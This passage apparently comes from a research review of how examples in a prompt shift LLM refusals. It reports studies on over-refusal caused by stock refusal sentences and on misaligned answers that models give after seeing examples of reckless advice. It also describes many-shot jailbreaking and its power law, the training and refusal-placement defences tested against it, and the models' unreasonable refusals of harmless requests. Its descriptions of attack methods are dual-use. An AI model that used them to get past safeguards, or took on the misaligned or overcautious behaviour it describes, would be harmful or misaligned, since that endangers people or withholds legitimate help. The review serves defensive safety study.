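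### Why a stock sentence might cause over-refusal

Some clues come from Kim and Kim, who fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 refusals, changing only how the refusals were written. After training on full refusals, Llama answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning of each refusal to the end raised the share to 60%, and removing the sentence raised it to 71%.

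The length of the refusals doesn't explain the difference. With the reasons cut to one sentence, about as long as the stock sentence, Llama answered 74%. The meaning of the stock sentence doesn't fully explain it either. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, Llama answered only 44%, although the phrase isn't a refusal. With 15 different refusal sentences instead of one, Llama answered 55%.

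They suggest that a fixed opening encourages the model to associate refusing with alarming words instead of with the meaning of the request. To test this, they added the opening only to refusals of requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "steal", Llama answered 52% of harmless questions about stealing, down from 64%. For "shoot", the share fell from 88% to 72%.

The effect was mostly limited to the chosen word, but Llama also answered fewer harmless questions about money, whatever the chosen word was. The share it answered fell from 60% to 36% when the word was "money" and to 42% with each of the other four. With only 50 test questions per word, the smaller differences are unreliable, but a drop of nine questions in all four cases is hard to dismiss. Even developers who control exactly which refusals contain the stock sentence may not control which harmless requests it affects.

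Llama also answered more harmless questions when its training refusals gave specific reasons, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal, instead of referring only to "this kind of behavior". It answered 80% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on the specific reasons and 66% after training on the vague ones. With specific reasons, it also answered slightly more harmful requests (4% instead of 3% on AdvBench, and 5% instead of 2% on MaliciousInstruct). A deployer could easily write specific reasons into refusal examples, but Kim and Kim tested this only in training.

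### Pairs of similar requests

A single example of a refusal can fit more than one rule. If the refused request was about killing a person, the refusal fits a rule against helping murderers, but also a rule against any request containing "kill". Adding an answered question about killing a Python process would rule out the second rule. Matched pairs like this seem like a natural way to help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but nobody seems to have published a test that puts them in a prompt and measures refusals on both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest or OR-Bench.

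The closest experiments give mixed results. Kim and Kim's prompts contained both refusals and answers, but the answered requests were ordinary and didn't resemble the refused ones. Guo and Yuan used alternating labels, and Mazzoni and Failla used past moderation decisions. Both gave models examples of each kind of decision, but the models didn't reliably learn the difference in either experiment.

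Wang and colleagues ran XSTest with safety examples in the prompt, but they wrapped its requests in attacks. Their refusal rates also don't separate prompts with examples from those without, so we can't tell whether the examples caused over-refusal.

There is better evidence that pairs help in training. In *STAR-1* (2025), researchers trained reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests to make them safer, but the trained models refused some harmless requests on XSTest. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them. When the researchers added the 915 that remained after filtering to the training data, the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models didn't refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, averaged over two models. The models may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or they may just have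 become less likely to refuse any request, because all the added examples were answered requests.

A prompt with pairs would have the same ambiguity, since each pair adds an answer as well as a contrast. A fair test would compare matched pairs with pairs whose harmless request is on an unrelated topic, keeping the number and order of refusals the same. If only the matched pairs reduced over-refusal without increasing harmful compliance, the contrast would probably be the reason.

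### Examples that have nothing to do with refusing

Examples can change refusals even when the developer only wants to show the model how to do a task. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions based on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. Some models declined to choose an answer, and without examples Vicuna-7B did so most often, on 721 questions.

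Adding one to five examples reduced refusals in some models, but GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B refused about as often as before. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained the most accuracy from a single example, perhaps because it refused less. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable up to five examples, which suggests the first one mainly showed the models how to answer.

Fewer refusals are not clearly an improvement here. Cao and colleagues point out that every wrong option describes something illegal, so a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to decline. They also warn that examples could weaken safety in some models. Because every question has a lawful answer and none calls for a refusal, the benchmark can't show whether the examples moved the threshold for refusing or made the model better at telling apart requests it should and shouldn't refuse. It does show that the same kind of prompt can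 change how often one model refuses and have no such effect on another.

Answering an ordinary question can also make models less forthcoming. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, nine models were on average about 18 points less likely to give a critical opinion on a topic after first answering a neutral factual question about it.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

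In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt can cause it too. They gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families narrow examples of bad behaviour, then asked them harmless questions about other subjects. With 16 examples, 1% to 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning didn't reliably prevent the effect.

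Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context. Instructing the model to put safety first reduced the effect, and instructing it to prioritise the context increased the effect. These results are only weak support for their explanation, because most other explanations would predict the same.

Liu and colleagues found a gap in Gemini 3.1 Pro between reckless advice on finance or sports given as examples and the same advice given as documents. They repeated the comparison with ten separate sets of eight for each subject, and the gap was between 11 and 44 points every time, so it didn't depend on one particular choice of examples.

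A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. Human raters who didn't know which prompt produced each answer found much the same gap.

The bad behaviour also spread well beyond the subject of the examples. Liu and colleagues removed every test question about money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people, which left 35 of the 64. On these, Gemini gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after finance examples and 31.4% after sports examples. When the same advice appeared in documents, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%.

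They then presented one set of eight finance answers in several ways:

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Examples of the assistant's replies | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers marked as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers marked as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
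| Documents, with an instruction to continue in their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect when the prompt marked the answers as bad or as someone else's. This suggests that clearly marked examples of what not to do are less risky than unmarked ones, at least with this model.

In another test, the reckless answers appeared as real earlier turns of the conversation. Gemini gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time without an instruction to continue and about 50% of the time with one. With the instruction, the rate was nearly as high when the same text came from a tool, such as a search program, instead of the assistant. But Grok 4.1, given the instruction, gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after finance answers from the assistant and 1.0% of the time when those answers came from a tool.

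The effect is therefore far from universal. It was weak in Kimi K2.5. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect in open Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the larger models weren't more susceptible.

### Whether the model has changed persona

A change of persona fits these results better than threshold shift or discrimination, which don't apply because the test questions were harmless and the model had no reason to refuse them. On this account, the examples make the model more likely to act as an assistant that is reckless about everything. In support of this, Liu and colleagues found that describing a misaligned character, without giving any examples, also produced misaligned answers. The rates were 68.8% for finance and 42.2% for sports, compared with 41.4% and 23.4% for the examples in the same experiment.

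But the model may just be following instructions. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model will give reckless advice when the advice it is continuing is reckless, but not when it is safe. Gemini could have advised cutting off a lonely person's social support because it had taken on a reckless character, or because it had learned only to recommend the most extreme option. A better test would look for behaviour expected of a reckless character but absent from the examples, such as lying about its own mistakes.

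The effect of adding examples also fits poorly with the persona account. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, more examples of a character always make that character more likely. But Gemini's rate fell from 40.6% with two finance examples to 7.8% with 64. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could have caused the fall.

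They also looked for a cause inside another model, gpt-oss-20B, and found a direction in its internal states that corresponded to harmful content combined with an instruction to continue it. But steering the model along that direction didn't change its misaligned answers any more clearly than steering along unrelated directions. For now, "persona" is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but there is little evidence about what produces it.

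Bad advice may also spread less beyond its own topic when mixed with good advice. Liu and colleagues built a collection of documents, half harmful and half safe, and retrieved the eight most relevant to each question. When the prompt told Gemini to follow the documents' style, 18.8% of its answers to finance questions were unsafe. On the broader set of questions, only 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned, which wasn't significantly above zero statistically. For sports, half the answers to the broader questions were misaligned, but there were only 22 answers.

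These experiments don't show that every example that loosens a safety line will corrupt the model's other behaviour, because the examples they used contained bad advice. A deployer building an assistant for locksmiths would show good answers to questions about opening locks, and the persona account gives no obvious reason why those should make the model reckless about money or health. The experiments also can't show whether caution spreads in the same way. Safe documents produced no misaligned answers even without the instruction to continue, so there was no room for improvement.

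## How many-shot attacks push the line back, and what safety training changes

Users can supply examples just as deployers can, and a prompt with enough examples of harmful requests being answered can undo much of a model's safety training. Early chat models couldn't accept enough text for this to matter. During 2023, the longest prompts that models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, to as many as 10 million, enough for several novels.

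*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) began the study of many-shot attacks. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently, on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to giving violent or deceitful content. For plainly harmful requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answer as a malevolent character would. Some of the team repeated the attack on HarmBench with separate code, and it succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other attack in that benchmark.

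The subject of the examples made some difference. When all of them concerned discrimination, Claude 2.0 became no more willing to help with deception, although the prompt contained just as many compliant answers. In other cases, examples about one subject did increase compliance on another, so the subjects don't have to match exactly. But the number of compliant answers alone can't explain why the discrimination examples didn't carry over to deception.

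### The power law

Counting harmful replies is a poor way to track an attack's progress, because the count can stay at zero while the model is moving steadily towards compliance. Anil and colleagues therefore recorded the probability that the model gave to particular harmful replies. They took the negative logarithm, which is 0 for a certain reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Its average followed a power law:

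−E[log P(harmful reply)] = C n^(−α) + K

Here E is the average over requests and n is the number of examples. C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly the curve falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses. (Bigelow and colleagues' formula uses α differently: there, a larger α means that later examples add less.) Strictly, the starting point is the value at one example, since the formula has no finite value at zero. If K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

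log(−E[log P]) = log C − α log n

C sets the height of this line, and α sets its steepness. With α = 0.5, halving the left side of the original formula always takes four times as many examples, whether from 1 to 4 or from 64 to 256.

Performance on six harmless tasks, including trivia and common-sense questions, followed the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, removing the effect could also damage the model's ability to learn useful tasks from examples. But the similar curves are fairly weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because power laws are common and several other formulas fitted Arora and colleagues' curves about as well as their own. Anil and colleagues also found two simplified attention mechanisms that produce power laws, but left it to others to test whether real models use either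 one.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful reply. We would expect this if the attack exploits in-context learning, which tends to improve with model size.

### What training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues then tracked C and α through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised C, so harmful replies became less likely when the prompt contained few examples. Neither reduced α or noticeably changed K.

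Suppose K is 0 and an attack succeeds once the left side of the formula falls to 1, which for a single request is a probability of about 37%. The attack then needs C^(1/α) examples. The figures below are invented.

| Model | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| After training that doubles C | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| After training that halves α | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

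Doubling C means an attack needs four times as many examples. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this may be enough for a model that can only read short prompts, but it offers little lasting protection as context windows grow. Halving α squares the number of examples needed. Raising K above 1 would be better still, because no number of examples could then bring the curve down to the target. Anil and colleagues recommend that developers aim for one of these last two changes.

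Arora and colleagues' results don't quite agree with the other team's about K, the level at which the curves flatten out. For harmful requests, their K, expressed as a negative logarithm, is 0.16 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.94 for the tuned version, so the floor is higher after tuning. The disagreement could come from the models or from the way each team fitted its curves.

Both teams also measured the probability of fixed replies, and that probability can fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less varied, so any reply the model wouldn't have produced on its own becomes less likely, whether or not it is harmful. Anil and colleagues ran extra experiments to rule this out as the main reason for the rise in C.

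Anil and colleagues tested whether general safety training fails simply because it contains no many-shot attacks. They fine-tuned a model to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it with up to 30. C rose again and α hardly moved. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave the same result, and varying the share of attacks in the training mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference. Dai and Patel's OLMo results are similar in one respect, as reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall without changing the effect of harmless examples.

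After enough supervised training, showing the model harmless replies no longer made further harmless replies more likely, presumably because it had already learned to give them. A deployer who added refusals to such a model's prompt might therefore gain very little, while an attacker's examples would still have an effect.

### Training that flattened the slope

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning can change the exponent after all. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The two researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples: many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply, ordinary conversations, and a few number-sequence tasks meant to preserve in-context learning.

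They also tried a filter that removes from a user's text any markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Without the markers, an invented conversation looks less like a real one. Half the attacks in the training data were adapted to get past this filter.

Fine-tuning made the slope flat or slightly upward on three of the four test sets, so further examples no longer made harmful replies more likely. On the other set, the slope was still downward but half as steep as with the filter alone. The table shows the share of replies that two judge models rated appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 28 examples for the third set and 48 for the others. Where the judges differed, it shows both figures.

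| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The second and third sets came from sources that weren't in the training data, so the model had learned more than how to handle the attacks it had seen. Without any fine-tuning, the filter worked well on the three sets of harmful requests, where 99% or 100% of replies were appropriate. On insults, the figure was only 27% or 46%, depending on the judge. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the filter worked partly because the 8-billion-parameter model was too weak to make sense of the altered format, which a more capable model might understand.

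Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the adapted attacks in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model didn't generalise. But the two studies also differ in whether they tested on longer attacks than they trained on. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on attacks three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the dataset, and never tested with more than 48, so the flat slope might not continue past the lengths the model saw in training.

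Their own projection gives some reason for concern. On the test set where the slope stayed downward, they expected harmful replies to begin at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They thought this was out of reach because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attack of the projected length would fit easily, and someone could have tested it.

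### What the fix cost

If attacks and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, fine-tuning against the attacks should make the model worse at learning from harmless examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this by having the model convert strings of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens", a task it could learn only from its prompt. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. This is encouraging, but it is only one task, and it is fairly similar to the number sequences in the training data.

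Their attempts to block attacks without relying on fine-tuning alone were less successful. They added vectors to the model's activations to help it distinguish its own text from the user's. The vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or disrupted ordinary in-context learning too. This fits Anil and colleagues' suspicion that the attack is hard to separate from ordinary in-context learning. Fine-tuning may succeed because it can teach the model which examples to follow, whereas a fixed vector affects them all.

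The fix didn't increase over-refusal. On 200 harmless requests from OR-Bench that sound alarming, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer than the original, and on 200 toxic ones it refused at least as many. So it got better at telling the two apart, at least on short prompts. Its MT-Bench score went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within chance.

When the judges compared replies from long harmless conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. When they saw the replies separately, they found both models' about equally acceptable. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explained less, and they think more varied conversations in the training data would help. The fine-tuned model's refusals were better because they were tailored to the request, while the original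 model's were short and generic.

### Length against content

In an ordinary many-shot attack, adding examples makes the prompt both longer and more harmful, so either could explain a change in attack success. Kim and colleagues separated the two by filling prompts of the same length with different numbers of harmful examples. At the full length of 128,000 tokens, one version had 128 long examples and another had 2,048 short ones. Attack success depended mainly on prompt length. The number of examples only changed the point at which success began to fall.

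Attack success fell at some prompt lengths, which the power law doesn't predict. When the prompt also contained an adversarial instruction, success rose at short lengths, fell at intermediate ones and rose again near the maximum. With a harmless instruction, the models were vulnerable mostly near the maximum. Part of the disagreement with the power law may come from how success was measured. Kim and colleagues counted harmful replies, and a model can become more likely to start one particular compliant reply without producing more harmful answers overall.

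Kim and colleagues found that, in several models, ordinary prose weakened refusals at least as much as harmful examples did. They conclude that long prompts make refusals unreliable regardless of their content.

This would help explain a strange result from Llama-3.1-8B. In the base model, harmful examples made harmful replies more common and harmless examples did not, as one would expect. In the instruction-tuned model, harmful examples had less effect than in the base model, but harmless ones had more. Meta had reported using supervised fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot attacks. Perhaps the model learned to resist long runs of harmful examples in particular and remained vulnerable to other long prompts. One weakness of the comparison is that a base model doesn't tend to refuse, so a low rate of harmful replies may only mean that its answers were poor.

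In Dai and Patel's results, the share of harmful examples made a difference even when the total stayed the same, so length is unlikely to be the only factor. Their prompts were much shorter than Kim and colleagues' longest ones, though. Most likely, content matters in prompts of moderate length, while extreme length can weaken refusals by itself, especially when an instruction also discourages refusal. A company that checks long prompts only for harmful examples would miss failures caused by length.

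### More time to reason

Models that reason before answering may be less easily led by examples, even if they haven't been trained against the attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In one set of tests, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage. The passage contained a many-shot attack that pushed them towards a wrong answer, such as 42 for every problem.

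The longer the models reasoned, the less often such attacks worked, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In a few settings, the success rate rose with a little more reasoning before falling with further reasoning. The power law has no term for reasoning, so its constants may describe a model only at one level of reasoning effort.

The results for harmful requests were mixed. In a different attack, another model kept rewording the request and often found a version that didn't clearly break the policy, and extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but can't make an ambiguous law clear. The arithmetic task included an explicit instruction to ignore the passage, while a model deciding whether to refuse often has no instruction that definite.

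### Current models

Developers report that their newest models resist attacks much better than earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. OpenAI tested both models without the extra filters it uses in its products. In one test, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. Another test used attackers that adapted over several turns. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just stricter.

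These tests don't show what happened to the exponent. OpenAI plots results from the multi-turn test against the number of attempts an attacker makes, whereas the power law concerns the number of examples in a single prompt. Anthropic's summaries are also too broad to show the exponent. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefill, where the prompt supplies the beginning of the model's reply. The prefill result may be relevant because many-shot attacks also include text written as if the assistant had said it. In a later report, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

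Resistance to one attack doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 on three jailbreak tests, none of them many-shot. Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 on the two direct-attack tests but only 20 on PAIR, which adapts to the model's replies. Claude-4.5 scored at least 96 on all three, and Qwen3.5-27B scored at least 99.

The survey *SoK* (2026) examines whether newer models look safer only because they were trained on the benchmarks. Their advantage over older models was 40.2% on HarmBench and 36.0% on new requests they had probably not seen, so *SoK* concludes that most of the improvement is real. But fine-tuning two older models on HarmBench reduced attack success by 27.9% on that benchmark and 26.1% on the new requests. Training on a benchmark can evidently improve results on unfamiliar requests too, so the new requests are a weaker check than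 they seem.

Newer releases aren't always more robust. OpenAI found that gpt-5.2-instant did worse than gpt-5.1-instant on a set of known jailbreaks. It attributed this partly to grading errors and partly to a real decline on some illicit requests. The reasoning version of the same release improved.

Most jailbreak tests also begin with an empty conversation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested three attacks on seven models with different prior contexts and found that the same attack could become substantially more or less successful. A high robustness score from an empty conversation therefore doesn't establish that a model will be as robust after a hundred turns.

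The experiments that put harmful examples in the prompt give more direct evidence on recent models. The examples weakened refusals in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 and Gemma-4-31B, so many-shot attacks still work on some models released in 2026. They barely affected GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, at the lengths researchers have tried. For the strongest commercial models, a published curve of harmful replies against the number of examples would be much more informative than another overall jailbreak score.

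## Can safety examples hold against opposing examples?

A deployer facing a many-shot attack can respond by adding safety examples to the prompt. Three experiments have tested prompts that contain both refusals and answers to harmful requests. The experiments used different models and numbers of examples, but they differed most in where they placed the refusals.

### Refusals at the start of the prompt

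Wei and colleagues put one or two refusals at the start of the prompt, where a developer would normally put them, followed by the attacker's harmful examples. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against Vicuna on AdvBench.

| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

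Two examples of refusals nearly stopped the attack when it used one harmful example, but with ten, it still succeeded more than half the time. Most of the benefit came from the first refusal, and the second lowered the attack's success rate by at most three percentage points.

In the table, two refusals in the prompt cut the odds of a harmful reply about ninefold against one harmful example, by less than a third against five, and about fivefold against ten. These results don't fit Wei and colleagues' theory, in which a refusal changes the odds by the same factor however many harmful examples the prompt contains. The ninefold figure is very imprecise because it depends on a rate of 1%, but rounding can't explain the difference between the other two.

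Anil and colleagues tested much longer attacks on Claude 2.0. They recorded the model's own refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand, and put all 20 before attacks with 8 to 205 harmful examples. Against the longest attack, the refusals lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%. With 256 test questions, chance could explain much of that difference, although the refusals helped slightly at every length.

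Adding more refusal examples might have helped further, but Anil and colleagues considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack. A deployer would have to choose the examples before knowing how long an attack will be, and every ordinary conversation would include the extra text.

### Why the written warning did better

In the same experiment, a written warning lowered attack success from 61% to 2%. A paragraph before the attack told Claude that the upcoming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it could refuse if answering went against its principles. A one-sentence reminder followed the user's question.

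The experiment can't show whether the warning worked better than the refusals because it was a written instruction or because of where it was placed. The warning appeared at both ends of the prompt, with a reminder just before Claude's reply. The refusals appeared only at the start, and up to 205 harmful examples separated them from the question.

There is some evidence that the position of safety examples mattered. In *PANDAS* (2025), neither a written reminder in Llama-3.1-8B's system prompt nor refusal examples at the start made much difference against 64 or 128 harmful examples.

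A fair comparison would test the warning and the refusals separately at the start, at the end and at both ends. It would also test them together, since Wang and colleagues found that refusal examples can weaken a written safety prompt. It should include harmless requests too, because Anil and colleagues left the warning's side effects to future work, and some of the fall to 2% could be a threshold shift that makes the model refuse more harmless requests as well.

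### One refusal after the user's request

Attack success against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench depended on where Chen and colleagues' single refusal appeared in the prompt. It was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. In the end position, the model reads the user's real request first, then a fixed harmful request about bypassing security checks and a short refusal of it, and then writes its own reply.

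This arrangement is strange because the assistant has just dealt with the most recent request while the user's own request is still waiting. Chen and colleagues don't explain what makes the model return to the user's request. From their description, the sample exchange could be part of the user's message, in which case the model may treat it as an illustration attached to the question. It could also form separate turns, in which case the model has to return to an earlier turn.

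The models seem to return to harmless requests. With the refusal at the end, Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its scores on two long-document tests fell by at most 0.4 points. Llama could not have kept its scores this close if it had lost track of the questions.

The effect on harmful requests is less clear, because the judge only checked whether the reply was harmful. A reply that repeated the refusal of the sample request, or commented on the sample exchange, would count as a success for the defence. The 4.2% is also suspiciously low. In *PANDAS*, the same model gave harmful answers to 26% of HarmBench requests with no examples. That figure counts a request if any of three attempts succeeded, but the average success rate for a single attempt must still have been at least 8.7%, so the closing refusal seems to do more than cancel the attack.

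*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) gives more reason to worry about putting examples after a question. Cobbina and Zhou moved the same five examples between four positions in prompts for ordinary tasks. Moving them from just before the question to just after it changed over 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. The harm was greatest in small models. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised news articles, the examples improved 49% of summaries if placed at the start of the system prompt, but only 1% if placed last. Chen and colleagues may have avoided such losses because they added only one short exchange, but a deployer should check this on its own tasks.

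### Other models, longer attacks and harmless requests

The defence also worked on two commercial models, although they resisted the attack much better to begin with. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals at the start | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
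| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the closing refusal removed more than half of the successful attacks, while ten refusals at the start removed almost none.

Chen and colleagues also tried two multi-turn attacks, one of which had succeeded against GPT-4o on every AdvBench request. With the closing refusal, both attacks had a success rate of exactly 0.0% on all four models and both benchmarks. Perhaps the refusal interrupts these attacks at every turn, but 16 results of exactly zero are unusual enough that someone should repeat the experiment.

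The defence remained effective against longer attacks. With 32 to 256 harmful examples, attack success stayed at or below about 4% for Llama and Qwen, and below 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Without the defence, attack success at 256 examples reached 10.7% for Gemini and 12.1% for DeepSeek.

It is unclear how many examples some of the other figures are based on. Chen and colleagues report Llama's 63.5% for 32 harmful examples in one place and for 64 in another, and Qwen's 39.5% appears under both 32 and 256. This makes it hard to tell how strong the undefended attack was with each number of examples, but it doesn't explain the gap between 58.0% and 4.2%.

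The closing refusal barely increased over-refusal. Llama's rate on XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, which is less than one more refusal across the 250 safe questions. The largest increase was for Qwen on OKTest, from 1.6% to 3.2%. By comparison, a training method called MUSE raised Llama's rate on XSTest to 28.0%, and attacks on the model still succeeded 25.0% of the time.

However, Chen and colleagues don't mention putting harmful examples before these harmless questions. If they left those examples out, the test shows that the refusal does little damage in an ordinary conversation. It doesn't show that the model can still recognise a harmless request during an attack, because an assistant that refused everything after 32 harmful examples would get the same results.

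### Opposing gradients or recency?

Chen and colleagues explain the defence with the same account they give of the attack, in which reading examples resembles fine-tuning on them. The harmful examples shift the model's internal state in one direction and the refusal shifts it back:

ΔZ ≈ ΔZ_harm + ΔZ_safe

Here ΔZ is the total shift in the internal state for the user's request. They argue that one refusal can outweigh so many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to map many different harmful requests to a small "refusal" region. A clear refusal then produces a strong, concentrated gradient towards that region, while the harmful examples produce weaker, scattered ones.

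This could explain why one refusal is enough, but not why it has to come last, since a sum doesn't depend on order. Under the formula, ten similar refusals at the start should also do far more than one, but they lowered attack success only to 55.0%, compared with 58.0% for one.

A more basic problem is that the formula can't be literally true when the refusal comes after the user's request, which is the one position where the defence works well. In models like Llama and Qwen, the internal state at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the request therefore can't change the states already computed for it. It can only affect later states, including the one where the reply begins. Chen and colleagues could apply the formula to the state at the end of the prompt instead, but they report no measurements of the internal state with the refusal added.

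Recency fits the results better. Dai and Patel found a similar pattern for harmful examples, which usually raised compliance most when they came last. On HarmBench, the refusal lowered the log odds of a harmful answer by 0.23 when placed at the start, with 32 harmful examples after it, and by 0.86 when placed in the middle, with 16 after it. If the refusal loses a fixed share of its effect with each harmful example that follows it, that share is about 8%.

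With no harmful examples after it, the refusal should then lower the log odds by about 3.2, which gives an attack success rate of 7%, compared with a measured rate of 4.2%. The same calculation for AdvBench predicts 6.5%, compared with a measured 4.5%. Forgetting could therefore explain most of the difference between the positions, although this is only one check per benchmark on a single model.

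The model seems to apply the closing refusal to harmful requests in particular, and to give a refusal more weight when it is recent. If it were just copying the last reply, it would have refused many of XSTest's harmless questions, but it refused very few. Neither tendency explains why ten refusals at the start had so little effect. Refusals after the first may add less, as in Wei and colleagues' results, or those ten may have been worse examples.

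To separate the two explanations, researchers could write a prompt that starts with 32 harmful examples and ends with the user's request. They would put one refusal and 16 ordinary exchanges in between, with the refusal either first or last. Both versions would contain the same examples, so attack success should be the same if the shifts simply add up. If recency matters, attack success should be lower when the refusal comes directly before the request.

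A second test should replace the refusal that Chen and colleagues put after the user's request with an ordinary question and answer. If attack success fell nearly as far, the defence would work mainly by interrupting the conversation rather than through the refusal itself.

### Who controls the end of the prompt

A defence that has to come last only works for someone who can add text after the attacker's. A company with its own chat service can do this because its software assembles the prompt. It can add the refusal after the user's message before sending everything to the model, which took about 0.05 seconds in Chen and colleagues' test. It has to do this for every message, since the user's next one would otherwise come after the refusal. If the assistant reads web pages or search results, the refusal has to be added again after each new piece of text.

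Defending the model is harder when the attacker assembles the prompt. Anil and colleagues point out that the plain many-shot attack requires access through an API, the interface that software uses to send prompts to a model. Ordinary chat services such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert invented earlier turns. An API customer can write the whole prompt, so only the company running the model can add anything after it. If the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody else can add to the prompt.

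Deployers can easily control the examples in a system prompt, but those examples come before everything the user writes, and the refusal Chen and colleagues tested had the least effect at the start of the prompt.

None of the three experiments tested safety examples against an attacker who expected them and adapted to them. Wei and colleagues' attacker only added more harmful examples, and Anil and colleagues used the same kind of attack with and without the defences. Chen and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, even though their defence uses the same published example for every model and request. A deployer could write its own example and keep it secret, but Chen and colleagues didn't test how well other examples work.

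Such a test could change the results considerably. On Vicuna, Wei and colleagues' two example refusals were far less effective against attack strings developed with those refusals in the prompt than against strings developed without them.

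## Written rules and examples in system-prompt safety policies

Sample refusals in the system prompt have done little to stop attacks, so deployers could state the policy as written rules instead. The fourth view is that training and written rules should determine where the model draws safety lines, and examples should only clarify those lines.

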